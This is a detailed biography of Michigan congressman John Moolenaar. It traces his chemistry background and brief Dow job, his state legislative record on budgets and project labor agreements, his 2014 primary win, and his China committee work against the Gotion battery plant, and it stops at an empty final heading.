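# John Moolenaar: a professional biography, from Dow chemist to chair of the House China committee

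## Chemistry training, Dow Chemical and early work in Midland

John Moolenaar is a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from Michigan, in office since January 2015. Since April 2024 he has chaired the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Reporters often call it the House China committee, and its work includes AI chips and Chinese AI models. Moolenaar trained as a chemist, and short accounts of his life often mention a job at Dow Chemical, but it is hard to establish how much of a career he had there.

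### Midland, Hope College and Harvard

Midland is a city of about 42,500 people in central Michigan. Herbert Henry Dow founded the Dow Chemical Company there in 1897. The company is one of the world's largest chemical producers and still has its headquarters in the city. The Dow family's name is on the library, the public gardens, the minor-league ballpark and a high school.

Moolenaar was born in Midland in 1961 and graduated from Herbert Henry Dow High School in 1979. He earned a bachelor's degree from Hope College in Holland, Michigan, in 1983 and a Master of Public Administration from Harvard in 1989. These dates come from his entry in the Biographical Directory of the United States Congress, which appears in *MOOLENAAR, John (1961-)*, a page in Voteview's database of congressional votes.

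Sources disagree about whether Moolenaar's first degree was a BA or a BS. The Biographical Directory and the Michigan Department of Education's *Legislator Details*, a state record of his service, list a BA. The New Netherland Institute's *John Moolenaar 1961*, a profile from a group devoted to Dutch American history, lists a BS. The two official records are the better authorities, but the difference matters little, since every account that names his subject gives it as chemistry.

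The Master of Public Administration (MPA) is a professional degree for people who work, or plan to work, in government or nonprofit organizations. Students take economics, policy analysis and management. Harvard awards the degree through the Kennedy School, its school of government. Moolenaar's official biographies give only "Harvard", but EntityFacts' *John Moolenaar*, a page built from the open database Wikidata, names the Kennedy School. By 28 he had degrees in chemistry and public administration, and most of his later work drew on the second.

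### The jobs before the legislature

Moolenaar was sworn in as a state representative in January 2003, more than thirteen years after he received his Harvard degree. The official biographies give dates for only one post in that period, his seat on the Midland City Council from 1997 to 2000. The order of everything else has to be inferred.

*Senate Resolution No. 199* (2014), a tribute that Moolenaar's Michigan Senate colleagues adopted as he left for Congress, gives the fullest list of his employers. After both degrees, it lists an organization called MITECH+, Dow Chemical and the Middle Michigan Development Corporation, followed by a school post, university teaching and the city council. If the list is chronological, he worked at Dow after 1989 and after MITECH+.

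*Congressman John Moolenaar*, a biography on the website of the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that Congress funds to support democracy abroad, gives a different order. It says he started as a chemist after Hope College, moved into business development and then became a school administrator. The Biographical Directory also lists him as a chemist, businessman and school administrator, in that order. This order is more likely. A laboratory job suits a new chemistry graduate better than someone fresh from a school of government, and the senators were praising a colleague in their tribute and had no need to list his employers in order. If this order is right, he worked at Dow at some point between 1983 and 1989.

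Moolenaar was director of business development at MITECH+, according to *State Senator John Moolenaar*, his entry in the 2011–2012 Michigan Manual, the state's official handbook. MITECH+ was a Midland-area organization that connected employers with educators, steered students toward careers that local firms needed to fill, and encouraged start-ups. Eggleston, in *MITECH+ has leadership change with addition of new CEO*, credited its departing head with the Fast Start Chemical Process Program, a training scheme, and with the creation of the MidMichigan Innovation Center, a support body for entrepreneurs. The departing head was leaving for a job at Dow Kokam, also in Midland, and the incoming chief executive had spent 30 years at Dow.

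He ran the Small Business Center at the Middle Michigan Development Corporation, according to *John Moolenaar District 4* (2021), a profile by the child-advocacy group Michigan's Children. The profile's details need some caution because it dates his first election to Congress to November 2015, a year late, but the Senate tribute confirms the employer. The tribute is also the only evidence that he taught at Saginaw Valley State University, a public university in the next county, and it does not include what he taught or for how long.

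His last job before the legislature was probably as an administrator at the Midland Academy of Advanced and Creative Studies, a charter school, which is publicly funded but operates outside the local district's control. The Michigan Department of Education's record lists his occupation as "school administrator" ahead of "chemist". The Michigan Manual calls him a "former" council member but an "administrator" at the academy, which suggests he kept some tie to the school while he was a state senator, though the wording could equally be careless.

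His first elected office was a seat on the city council. Midland has a council–manager government, in which elected members set policy and hire a professional manager to run the city. His biographers give the years he served but don't describe his votes or causes.

### How far the label "Dow chemist" holds

Four of the accounts mention that he worked at Dow: the 2014 Senate tribute, a campaign endorsement from the same year, the Michigan's Children profile and a short election report by the news site Bridge Michigan (2022). The last two specify that he was a chemist. None of the four gives a start or end date, his department or his duties. No fuller account from Dow, a Midland newspaper or Moolenaar himself has surfaced.

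A figure of eight months for Moolenaar's time at Dow circulates online, attributed to his official House biography. The citation dates that biography to December 2012, almost two years before he won a seat in Congress, and gives an access date of May 2015. By January 2017, the Office of Congressman John Moolenaar's *Biography* described him as a former chemist and business development director, without mentioning Dow or any length of service. The September 2022 version also omitted both. An older copy of *John Moolenaar*, the online entry that now gives the figure, mentions the Dow job but not the eight months. The House page may have included the figure in 2015, and his staff may have removed it later. The figure is plausible, but for now it cannot be traced to its origin.

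His own office's failure to mention the job is better evidence that it was minor. A Midland politician would have an obvious reason to advertise a spell in industrial research at the district's most famous company, but his House biographies, the Michigan Manual and the Biographical Directory all omit Dow. When he launched a caucus on chemistry in 2016, his staff cited his bachelor's degree as his background in the subject and did not mention that he had worked as a chemist.

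The grandest account of Moolenaar's business career comes from Tea Party Express, a conservative political action committee that endorsed him before the August 2014 Republican congressional primary. Its director, Taylor Budowich, called him a "business leader" at MITECH+ and Dow who had played a "vital role" in the development and expansion of both. The claim is not credible for Dow, which was more than eighty years old and already a giant when he left college. Every other source that describes his work there calls him a chemist. The claim is easier to accept for MITECH+, where his job was business development, though Budowich presented it as a company like Dow when its work was networking, training and support for other people's businesses.

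Moolenaar therefore probably did once work as a chemist at Dow, but "Dow chemist" is a misleading description of his working life. The jobs listed with specific titles are in economic development and school administration. Those jobs involved dealing with employers, budgets and public bodies, and they led more naturally to a council seat and the statehouse than laboratory work would have.

### Chemistry again, in Congress

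Moolenaar returned to the subject of chemistry in Congress, where he joined the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. On April 27, 2016, he and Dan Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat on the committee, launched the Congressional Chemistry Caucus, a voluntary group of members with no power over legislation. The Office of Congressman John Moolenaar's *Moolenaar & Lipinski Announce Bipartisan Congressional Chemistry Caucus* (2016) lists twelve other founding members, seven Republicans and five Democrats, and gives the group's aims as teaching Congress and the public about the benefits of chemistry, stressing sound science in policy, and drawing students into the field.

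Chemical Processing's *ACS Celebrates Launch Of Bipartisan Congressional Chemistry Caucus* (2016) names three organizations that worked with Lipinski and Moolenaar to set up the caucus: the American Chemical Society, which represents chemists, the American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, and the National Association of Chemical Distributors. In Lipinski's announcement, available as Vote Smart's *Lipinski and Moolenaar Announce New Congressional Chemistry Caucus*, the American Chemistry Council's chief executive, Calvin Dooley, pointed to $164 billion of planned investment driven by cheap shale energy. He hoped the caucus would make sure Congress did its part to help.

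The arrangement has lasted. A recruiting sheet from the Congressional Chemistry Caucus, which the American Chemistry Council, a manufacturers' group, keeps on its website, lists Moolenaar as one of six co-chairs, four of whom are now senators. Moolenaar gave the welcoming remarks at a later caucus reception on cleaning products hosted by the American Cleaning Institute, a trade association. In its write-up of the reception, *Congress Gets a Chemistry Lesson in Keeping it Clean*, the American Chemistry Council counted itself among the "members" of the caucus and asked for changes to the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on chemical safety.

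The most substantial product of the partnership with Lipinski was a bill, the Sustainable Chemistry Research and Development Act of 2019. Sustainable chemistry, also known as green chemistry, means making chemical products with fewer resources and with less release of hazardous substances. The text in the Congressional Record (2019) contains no ban on any substance and no sum of money. It works through coordination:

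- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy convenes a body of federal agencies, among them the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.
- That body agrees on a definition of sustainable chemistry and on ways to measure it, takes stock of the field in the United States, and reports to Congress.
- Each agency works the subject into its existing research grants, training and prizes, and may support partnerships that include at least one private-sector organization.

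The bill also included limits that a chemical company would welcome. Grants could go only to research at the "pre-competitive" stage, before rival firms develop their own products from it. Partnership money could not be used to support or expand a state's program for regulating chemicals, or to disparage a particular product. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's ranking member (its most senior member from the minority party), said in the debate that few bills win over both chemical companies and environmental advocates. The Office of Senator Coons' *Sustainable chemistry statements of support* includes endorsements from Dow and the cosmetics company Beautycounter.

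Moolenaar had two minutes to speak on the House floor on December 9, 2019, and he talked about cures, innovation and well-paid jobs. The committee's Democratic chairwoman, Eddie Bernice Johnson, had argued for reducing risks to health and the environment, but he did not address those risks. The House then passed the bill by voice vote, under a procedure that requires two-thirds support.

Congress folded the Sustainable Chemistry Research and Development Act into the annual defense authorization act, which President Trump vetoed. The bill became law after the House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 on December 28, 2020, and the Senate followed by 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021, according to the National Law Review's *Sustainable Chemistry Research and Development Act Passed* (2021). Moolenaar deserves some of the credit, but his share is limited because he joined the campaign near its end. *Sustaining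 Sustainable Chemistry*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the whole effort at nearly 17 years.

The results so far have been mainly planning. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set up a strategy team in the fall of 2021, according to its *Sustainable Chemistry Report* (2024). The team's federal plan came out on December 19, 2024, the date given in *White House OSTP Announces Availability of Federal Sustainable Chemistry Strategic Plan*, a notice by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. That was almost four years after enactment; the House bill had allowed two years for its equivalent, a "roadmap". Under the U.S. Code, the coordinating body ceases to exist on January 1, 2031.

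The chemical distributors who had helped create the caucus, by then renamed the Alliance for Chemical Distribution, later made Moolenaar the first winner of their ChemPolicy Champion award. In reasons published by the trade site CleanLink, they praised him for founding the caucus, for cosponsoring renewals of a federal program that protects chemical plants against terrorism, and for pressing the Internal Revenue Service to ease the burden of the Superfund excise tax, a levy on chemicals that helps pay for the cleanup of toxic sites. These reasons have little to do with research, so the award is better evidence that the industry found him useful than that he understands chemistry.

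He has kept up the connection as chair of the Select Committee. In October 2025 he and Sanford Bishop, a Georgia Democrat and founding member of the caucus, introduced a resolution supporting National Chemistry Week. The Alliance for Chemical Distribution welcomed it in *ACD Applauds House Resolution to Recognize the 36th Annual National Chemistry Week* (2025).

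## The Michigan legislature and the 2014 election to Congress

Moolenaar spent ten of the twelve years from 2003 to 2014 in the Michigan legislature, where he worked on budgets for much of that time. He served three terms in the state House, spent two years out of office, and returned for one term in the state Senate. He then won a Republican primary that he had looked likely to lose, and went on to win a seat in Congress.

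### Three House terms and a two-year wait

Moolenaar won the 98th House district, around Midland, in November 2002. In his first term he joined the Appropriations Committee, which handles state spending bills. In his second term he chaired the subcommittee for school aid and the state education department, according to the Michigan Department of Education. In his third term Republicans were in the minority, he no longer sat on Appropriations, and his highest post was minority vice chair of the Education Committee.

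*House Resolution No. 492*, a farewell tribute from his colleagues in the Michigan House of Representatives, credits him with helping to pass laws on education, environmental protection and economic development. It doesn't name any of the laws, so it is weak evidence of what he achieved there.

Term limits forced Moolenaar out of the state House at the end of 2008. Michigan voters had approved a constitutional amendment in 1992 that limited state representatives to three two-year terms in a lifetime, according to Ballotpedia's *Michigan House of Representatives elections, 2010*. Term limits also explain why he was out of the legislature for the next two years. Tony Stamas, the Midland Republican who had held the 98th district before Moolenaar, now held the local Senate seat. Senate terms last four years, so the seat was not up for election until 2010, the year Stamas reached his own limit,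 according to the Michigan Department of Education. Moolenaar thus succeeded Tony Stamas in both seats, and Jim Stamas later succeeded Moolenaar in both. It is unclear what Moolenaar did for a living in 2009 and 2010.

In November 2010 he won the 36th Senate district with 63.79% of the vote against the Democrat Andy Neumann. The district included ten counties and ran north and east from Midland to Lake Huron.

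### Writing the health budget

The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Manual 2011-2012* lists Moolenaar as chair of the committee on veterans, military affairs and homeland security, and as vice chair of Appropriations. He also sat on the committee for redistricting, the redrawing of electoral districts after the census every ten years. His most important post, though a less visible one, was chair of the Appropriations subcommittee for the Department of Community Health. Most of the department's budget went to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes that the federal government and the states fund jointly.

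The chair of that subcommittee introduced the department's spending bill each year. Moolenaar introduced Senate Bill 763, the bill for the fiscal year that began in October 2014, on February 11, 2014. It was a placeholder with no money in it, according to *2014 Senate Bill 763*, a page on MichiganVotes, a bill tracker run by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank. The Appropriations Committee sent a full version to the floor on April 29. A week later, a Democratic amendment to spend more on dental care for people on low incomes failed, 14 to 23, and the Senate passed the bill 32 to 5, with votes from 25 of the 26 Republicans and seven of the 12 Democrats.

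The bill provided $17.492 billion, of which $12.023 billion was federal money. The total was $118.3 million more than the Republican governor, Rick Snyder, had proposed, according to the Senate Fiscal Agency's *FY 2014-15 Community Health Budget*. The Senate also used $110 million from the state's general fund to cover a shortfall in a tax on health insurance claims. Moolenaar soon campaigned on having cut state spending, a claim this budget does little to support.

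SB 763 never became law under its own number. The Senate rejected it 0 to 38 on May 20, probably as a formality before negotiations with the House, and it died in June. LegiScan's *Votes*, a record of the bill's roll calls, refers readers to House Bill 5313 for the final budget. That omnibus bill funded all the state's departments.

### The vote against Medicaid expansion

The health budget included money for Medicaid expansion, which Moolenaar had voted against. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, or Obamacare, offered states federal money to extend Medicaid to more people. In 2013 a Democratic senator, Vincent Gregory, tried to add $1.53 billion of it to Moolenaar's budget for that year, according to MichiganVotes' *2013 Senate Bill 198*. The budget as first enacted did not include the expansion, and legislators took it up in a separate bill, HB 4714, which Snyder supported.

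The Senate passed HB 4714 on its second attempt, on August 27, 2013, by 20 votes to 18. All 12 Democrats and eight Republicans voted for it. Moolenaar voted against it. He argued in the debate that it would add to the federal debt left to later generations, and called it "the greatest expansion of government in our time".

In May 2014 he voted for SB 763, his own budget bill, which paid for the expansion. Sixteen other Republicans who had opposed HB 4714 also voted for that budget, according to Kiely (2014), *Misleading Michigan GOP Primary Voters*, published by the fact-checking site FactCheck.org. Moolenaar's campaign manager, Sarah Brooks, argued that because the legislature had created the expansion by statute, leaving the money out of a budget bill would not have ended it. The legislature's fiscal staff had confirmed this in writing. Brooks was right that a vote against the budget could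 not have repealed the expansion, but a senator could still have cast one in protest, and one Republican, Patrick Colbeck, voted no.

### The ban on project labor agreements

MichiganVotes' *Sen. John Moolenaar* counts 111 sponsorships and 9,247 votes over his ten years in the legislature. The Michigan Senate singled out three acts that he wrote. One created a council to develop the forest products industry, and another restored an aquifer protection program. The third, the Fair and Open Competition in Governmental Construction Act of 2011, had by far the largest effect and led to two years of litigation.

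It targeted project labor agreements, which are contracts with unions that set the terms of employment for everyone on a construction project. These agreements often ban strikes and include procedures for settling disputes. Once a public body adopts one, every contractor on the project has to follow it, including non-union firms.

The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill No. 165* (2011) barred public bodies from signing construction contracts, or spending money under them, if the contract or a subcontract had a term that required, prohibited, encouraged or discouraged agreements with unions. It also barred grants and tax breaks that came with such a condition. The ban covered the state, counties, cities, townships, school districts, community colleges and public universities.

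The main group behind the bill was Associated Builders and Contractors of Michigan, a trade association that campaigns against these agreements. The bill's supporters said the agreements shut out non-union firms and raised costs. When a Senate committee approved the bill 4 to 2, the association welcomed it as a step toward equality and fiscal responsibility, in a statement reprinted in The Truth About PLAs' *Michigan Senate Committee Hears Bill to Guarantee Open Competition*. Later that year, the association named Moolenaar its Legislator of the Year. The Senate passed the bill 26 to 12 on party lines, the House passed it 62 to 47, and Snyder signed it on July 19, 2011, according to MichiganVotes' *2011 Senate Bill 165 / Public Act 98*.

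Building unions sued within weeks. Their lawyer, John Canzano, had already questioned whether the text did what its sponsors wanted, in Michigan Building Trades' *Anti-union PLA bill first taketh away…then giveth back?* (2011). In February 2012 a federal judge, Victoria Roberts, blocked the Act because it conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions and collective bargaining. According to her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Michigan Building and Construction Trades Council et al v. Richard Snyder*, Flint's transit authority had dropped an agreement for a fueling facility, Mott Community College had stopped honoring one for work on its campus, and negotiations over a Wayne County jail had halted.

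Moolenaar introduced a rewritten version in April 2012, and Snyder signed it in June. MichiganVotes' *2012 Senate Bill 1085 / Public Act 238* calls it a "re-do" to get around the lawsuit. The new, narrower text barred public bodies from requiring or forbidding a project labor agreement, but a contractor could sign one voluntarily and still win public work. The legislature also added a statement that Michigan was acting as a "market participant".

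That phrase was meant to address the central legal question. States may not regulate labor relations that federal law protects, but a state that is buying something for itself has the same freedom as a private customer. Roberts blocked the second version too, reasoning that a real customer would decide project by project. In September 2013 the Sixth Circuit reversed her by two votes to one in *Michigan Building and Construction v. Richard Snyder* (2013). The majority reasoned that a private developer could refuse such agreements across the board, so Michigan could as well. As evidence that the Act was meant to save money, the majority quoted Moolenaar's statement that it guaranteed "equal opportunity and fiscal accountability".

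Judge Karen Nelson Moore dissented. The Supreme Court precedent the majority relied on concerned one project, the cleanup of Boston Harbor, while Michigan's law bound every local government on every contract, even where the money was private. Her argument is stronger on this point. The Flint transit authority and the college were the customers, and both had decided they wanted an agreement. The state overruled them, which looks more like setting labor policy than seeking a good price.

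It is less clear whether the Act saves money. The governor's lawyers cited reports that project labor agreements add 12 to 18 percent to the cost of public projects, while the unions cited studies that found no such increase. Krabill and Canell (2023) analyzed a repeal bill for the state Senate in *Fair and Open Comp. in Const. Act; Repeal*. They warned that repeal could reduce the number of eligible bidders and raise bids, but only where public bodies chose to use the agreements again.

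Opponents have tried several times to repeal the Act. The Senate voted for repeal by 20 to 15 on December 12, 2024, according to Open States' *SB 170*, but the bill reached the House at the end of the session and never left committee. Representative Joey Andrews introduced another repeal bill in May 2025, and LegiList's *HB 4447* shows it still in committee. The amended Act remained in the state's compiled laws in July 2025.

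### Camp retires and Mitchell spends

Dave Camp, a Midland Republican who had been in Congress since 1991 and chaired the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee, announced in March 2014 that he would retire. Moolenaar was the obvious successor. Bill Schuette, then the state's attorney general, had held the seat before Camp, and Gorchow (2014) wrote in *Moolenaar On Verge Of Stunning Loss To Newcomer Mitchell* of a "Midland dynasty" with Moolenaar as its heir. Several other legislators considered running but decided against it. Camp endorsed Moolenaar, and Schuette also backed him.

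Two Republicans ran anyway. Peter Konetchy, a software consultant with libertarian leanings, complained that Camp had handpicked his successor and handed over his staff and donors. Paul Mitchell, the retired chief executive of Ross Education, a chain of schools that trains people for health care jobs, had never held public office. He put about $3.2 million of his own money into the campaign, a sum Roll Call's *Michigan Primary Results* describes as a loan. Kiely ranked that amount second among all House candidates that year and put Mitchell's spending at more than five times Moolenaar's.

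Mitchell's commercials sometimes ran two or three times an hour, according to Carmody in *Candidates from different GOP factions vie for 4th District nomination*. They first introduced Mitchell as a job creator and then attacked Moolenaar as a false conservative. Moolenaar told a debate audience that he did not believe the seat was "up for sale".

The candidates had similar policies. Both wanted to repeal the Affordable Care Act, turn Medicaid into block grants to the states and reduce the federal role in mortgages. They differed most clearly over the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps foreign customers pay for American goods. Mitchell wanted to let it expire. In Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Pricey GOP Primary Race For Michigan's 4th Congressional District*, Moolenaar said it made little sense to stop lending while other countries kept subsidizing their exporters, though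 he also had "serious concerns" about reauthorizing the bank. His position was closer to that of an exporting manufacturer than to that of the free-market activists whose votes Mitchell was seeking.

In mid-July the Detroit Free Press and the television station WXYZ released an EPIC-MRA poll that put Moolenaar 23 points behind Mitchell. Ballotpedia's *Michigan's 4th Congressional District elections, 2014* gives Mitchell 50 percent, Moolenaar 23 and Konetchy 7 in the same poll, a gap of 27 points. The 23-point gap is the safer figure because Gorchow wrote the day after the release and built the article around it. Ballotpedia may have mistakenly entered the gap as Moolenaar's share.

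### What the advertisements got wrong

Kiely checked both campaigns' television commercials in the final weeks and found that both misled voters.

Moolenaar's commercial accused Mitchell of "lining his pockets" with $100,000 from President Obama's 2009 stimulus program. The actual amount was $93,418, which went to Ross Medical Education Center as tuition for laid-off workers who were retraining. There was no evidence that Mitchell had pocketed any of it.

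Mitchell made three charges against Moolenaar:

- **He wrote the bill to fund Obamacare in Michigan.** This was SB 763. Moolenaar did introduce it, and it did include the expansion money, but it was the annual health budget and he had voted against the expansion itself.
- **He voted for $500 million of stimulus money.** The vote was on a $6.83 billion human services budget in 2011, of which stimulus aid made up about 8 percent. Every Republican senator voted for it. The real dispute was over a 48-month lifetime limit on cash welfare, which Democrats opposed.
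- **He voted to raise taxes and fees 160 times.** The campaign's list had 170 votes, and 42 of them were procedural votes on bills that it also counted at final passage. It included tax increases from a 2005 package but left out the tax cuts tied to them, although the package as a whole lowered taxes by nearly $500 million over six years.

The third charge had some truth in it. Moolenaar had voted for many fee increases, partly because Michigan's legislature votes on each fee separately. Kiely reviewed only 106 of the 170 votes in detail before the election, so there is no exact count of the genuine increases. Mitchell made more claims and had a far larger budget, but Moolenaar's claim was arguably nastier because it implied personal enrichment.

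### How a 23-point deficit became a 16-point win

Moolenaar won the primary on August 5 with 52.4% of the vote, to 36.3% for Mitchell and 11.3% for Konetchy. The margin had moved 39 points in the roughly three weeks since the July poll.

Moolenaar's explanation to Michigan Public was that voters liked his efforts to reduce state spending and attract business. This does not convincingly explain the turnaround, because he had the same record in July, when he was losing.

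Before the vote, John Kaczynski, a policy specialist at Saginaw Valley State University, suggested to Carmody that Konetchy might decide the race by taking votes from Mitchell. Moolenaar received 34,399 votes, more than the 31,252 for Mitchell and Konetchy combined, so he would have won even if all of Konetchy's votes had gone to Mitchell.

Gorchow's prediction proved more accurate. Mitchell had been unknown until a couple of months earlier, so his support was likely to be soft, and Moolenaar still had two "trump cards" in Camp and Schuette, whom local Republicans loved. Gorchow expected that commercials and mailings with the two men could shift the numbers quickly. Moolenaar also began to answer Mitchell's attacks on television, though Gorchow thought he had waited far too long. Tea Party Express also endorsed Moolenaar and praised his vote against Medicaid expansion, which undercut the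 charge that he was a false conservative.

Money may have helped Moolenaar late in the primary campaign. His October report listed $447,929 in contributions, about six times the July figure. But the October report also covered the weeks after the primary, when donors had good reason to support a near-certain winner, so it doesn't show how much he had to spend before the vote.

The poll may also have been wrong. It sampled 800 people and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, which accounts for random sampling error but not for mistakes in predicting who will vote. Kaczynski thought turnout would be lucky to reach 25 percent. Without a second poll from late July, nobody can tell whether voters changed their minds late or the sample was bad. Most likely, Mitchell's lead was real but his support was weak, and Moolenaar's better-known allies won back Republicans who had heard from only one side.

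The general election was much easier. The district was safely Republican, and the Democrat, Jeff Holmes, had reported only $13,382 in contributions in July. The Detroit News endorsed Moolenaar, citing his experience in the legislature. On November 4 he beat Holmes 56.5% to 39.1%, with two minor candidates sharing the rest. Camp had won the same district with 63.1% two years earlier.

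## The US House and the succession to Mike Gallagher

Moolenaar entered Congress in January 2015 and first did committee work on farming, science and the budget, then later on health and education spending. China became his main subject only in 2023, after he joined the new House China committee and began opposing a battery plant planned for his district. He became the committee's chairman the next year, when Mike Gallagher resigned early from Congress.

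### From three committees to Appropriations

Moolenaar first served on the House committees on Agriculture, Budget, and Science, Space, and Technology, according to his congressional office. His seat on the science committee led to the chemistry caucus.

He moved up to the federal Appropriations Committee at the start of his second term, when the House elected him by resolution on January 6, 2017 (Congressional Record, 2017). Michigan had not had a member on the committee since 2011, or a Republican member since 2009, according to *Latest News* (2017), from his office.

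By 2021 Moolenaar was Michigan's senior member on the House Appropriations Committee. He sat on its subcommittees for agriculture and for labor, health and education, according to *Moolenaar to Serve on the Appropriations Committee for a Third Term* (2021), from his office. His experience writing Michigan's health budget suited him to the second. The priorities he listed were rural development, infrastructure, farmers, the Great Lakes, and research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease; they did not include defense or China.

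Appropriators do much of their work in large annual spending bills, so the number of bills in their own names is a poor measure of their influence. The sustainable chemistry bill that Moolenaar promoted became law as part of a defense act, while his 2023 bill on tax credits for Chinese-linked companies never got out of committee.

### The 2020 presidential election

In December 2020 Moolenaar and 125 other House Republicans signed a brief supporting Texas in *Texas v. Pennsylvania*, a lawsuit that asked the Supreme Court to intervene in the presidential election in four states Joe Biden had won, including Michigan. The Court refused on December 11 because Texas had no standing, or legal right to sue, over how another state ran its election.

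He took a different position in January. In *Moolenaar Statement on the Electoral College Results* (2021), from his office, he said he had "strong concerns" about the election, especially rushed changes to mail-in voting applications. But he argued that the Constitution allowed Congress only to count the votes the states had sent, and that no state legislature had contested its own result. He promised to accept the results.

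The next day, Republicans objected to the electoral votes of Arizona and Pennsylvania. The House rejected the Arizona objection by 303 to 121 and the Pennsylvania objection by 282 to 138, according to Ballotpedia's *Counting of electoral votes (January 6-7, 2021)*. *Congress certifies Biden as president, 3 Michigan GOP reps. object* (Olson and Figueroa, 2021) lists Jack Bergman, Lisa McClain and Tim Walberg as the three Michigan Republicans who supported both objections. Moolenaar was not one of them, and given his statement, he almost certainly voted no both times.

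In the December brief he supported one state's attempt to challenge other states' results, which is hard to reconcile with his January statement that elections belong to the states. He could answer that courts may settle disputes between states while Congress may only count electoral votes. Even so, his January position is more telling, because he went against much of his party when his vote counted.

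### A new district and five easy wins

After the 2020 census, Michigan redrew its congressional map and split the 4th district, which Moolenaar had represented since 2015, among three neighboring districts. The new map put his home in the city of Midland in the 8th district, which was based in Flint and Saginaw.

The 2nd district, in western Michigan, shifted east into much of Moolenaar's old district. Bill Huizenga, the Republican who held the seat, now lived in the redrawn 4th and ran there, leaving the 2nd open. Moolenaar therefore moved to Caledonia, a suburb of Grand Rapids, and ran for it. About 55 percent of the new district's 20 counties came from his old one, according to WCMU, a central Michigan public radio station. It included most of Midland County but not the city of Midland, so for the first time he ran without his hometown's voters.

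The 2022 election also brought his first primary opponent since 2014. Tom Norton, a combat veteran and former village president, wanted forensic audits of all federal elections and called Moolenaar an establishment candidate. Moolenaar beat him with 65.2% of the vote. He won his general elections comfortably too:

| Year | District | Democratic opponent | Moolenaar's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4th | Debra Wirth | 61.62% |
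| 2018 | 4th | Jerry Hilliard | 62.62% |
| 2020 | 4th | Jerry Hilliard | 65.00% |
| 2022 | 2nd | Jerry Hilliard | 63.68% |
| 2024 | 2nd | Michael Lynch | 65.14% |

### A committee that cannot pass bills

Republicans won control of the House in the 2022 elections, and the new Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, made a committee on China one of his first projects. He submitted *H. Res. 11* to create the committee on January 9, 2023, and the House adopted it the next day.

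H. Res. 11 allows the Select Committee to investigate the CCP's economic, technological and security progress and its competition with the United States, hold public hearings, publish reports and recommend policies, but gives it "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution". The Speaker appoints the members, some after consulting the minority leader, and chooses the chair. The resolution required all reports by December 31, 2024, so a new House would have to decide whether to continue the committee.

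The Select Committee therefore depends on other committees to act on its ideas, and they sometimes do. Much of its "Ten for Taiwan" report went into the defense policy law for fiscal 2024, according to Roll Call's *China committee eyes supply chain, biotech as Moolenaar takes helm*. Its chairman, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, and its ranking member, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, introduced a bill to ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The House passed the bill in about a week.

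McCarthy named Moolenaar to the Select Committee on January 23, 2023. *Speaker McCarthy names GOP Select Committee on China members* (2023), published by Dusty Johnson's office, quotes Moolenaar accusing China of buying American farmland, stealing inventions and threatening its neighbors. These were common Republican complaints at the time, but the Gotion plant became Moolenaar's own cause.

### The case for the Gotion plant

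Gotion Inc. is the American subsidiary of Gotion High-Tech, a Chinese battery maker. In 2022 it chose a site near Big Rapids, in Mecosta County, for a factory to make electric vehicle battery components. The county commissioners and two township boards voted unanimously for a zone that would let the factory operate almost tax free for decades, Michigan Public (2022) reported. The county administrator, Paul Bullock, called the factory a "once-in-a-century opportunity".

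Governor Gretchen Whitmer announced the project that October. It was to bring up to $2.364 billion of investment and 2,350 jobs, according to the State of Michigan's *Whitmer announces new battery component manufacturing facility in Big Rapids* (2022). The state pledged $175 million.

Supporters had good reasons to want the Gotion plant. Bridge Michigan reported in spring 2023 that Mecosta County's population had fallen 5.5 percent since 2010, to 40,720, and that the county had lost more than 1,000 jobs in recent years. Gotion promised production workers a starting wage of $24 an hour, or about $50,000 a year, in a county where the median household income was $48,440. "If the answer isn't Gotion, what is the answer?" asked Bill Pink, the president of Ferris State University in Big Rapids, who saw a chance to train students for high-tech careers.

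They also thought the fear of China was exaggerated. Randy Thelen, head of the regional development group The Right Place, said Michigan already had 52 other Chinese-owned companies. Chuck Thelen, who ran Gotion's North American operations, said he had never seen any sign of Communist Party activity in its American offices, and that the company was volunteering for a federal review of its investment.

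Opponents worried about the nearby Muskegon River, truck traffic, public subsidies and Chinese espionage. It is unclear how many people agreed with them at first. Big Rapids Township, next to the final site, mailed a survey to its 2,800 registered voters in early 2023, and the answers were almost evenly split.

### Moolenaar against Gotion

Tudor Dixon, the Republican candidate for governor, attacked the plant's Chinese ties in the 2022 campaign, before Moolenaar took up the issue. Moolenaar became the project's main opponent in Congress, and Interlochen Public Radio (2026) described him as the leader of the Republican lawmakers who opposed it.

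In October 2023, Moolenaar sent FBI director Christopher Wray questions about Chinese nationals and the site, according to his office's *Press Releases* (2023). On November 2, he and Darin LaHood of Illinois, where Gotion planned a second factory, introduced a bill they named the NO GOTION Act, short for "No Official Giveaways Of Taxpayers' Income to Oppressive Nations".

The bill would have barred companies tied to the CCP, Russia, Iran or North Korea from receiving the green-energy production tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, President Biden's 2022 climate and energy law. Moolenaar argued that taxpayers should not "pad the profits of a company beholden to the CCP".

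John Moolenaar drew his evidence from Gotion's own documents, which his office set out in *Moolenaar, LaHood Introduce NO GOTION Act* (2023). In a filing under the law on foreign agents, Gotion Inc. had described itself as "wholly owned and controlled by" its Chinese parent. The parent's bylaws required it to carry out party activities in line with the CCP's constitution. These documents are good evidence that the parent had formal duties to the party, but they do not show that the party had directed anything in Michigan, which was the point Chuck Thelen disputed.

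The House sent the bill to the Ways and Means Committee the day Moolenaar introduced it, and it went no further in that Congress, according to LegiScan's *US HB6175* (2023). Its sponsors were 43 Republicans and one Democrat. Moolenaar reintroduced it in January 2025, this time with a Democrat, Jared Golden of Maine, among the original cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, LaHood offer bill to disallow green energy production tax credits* reported.

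### How the project ended

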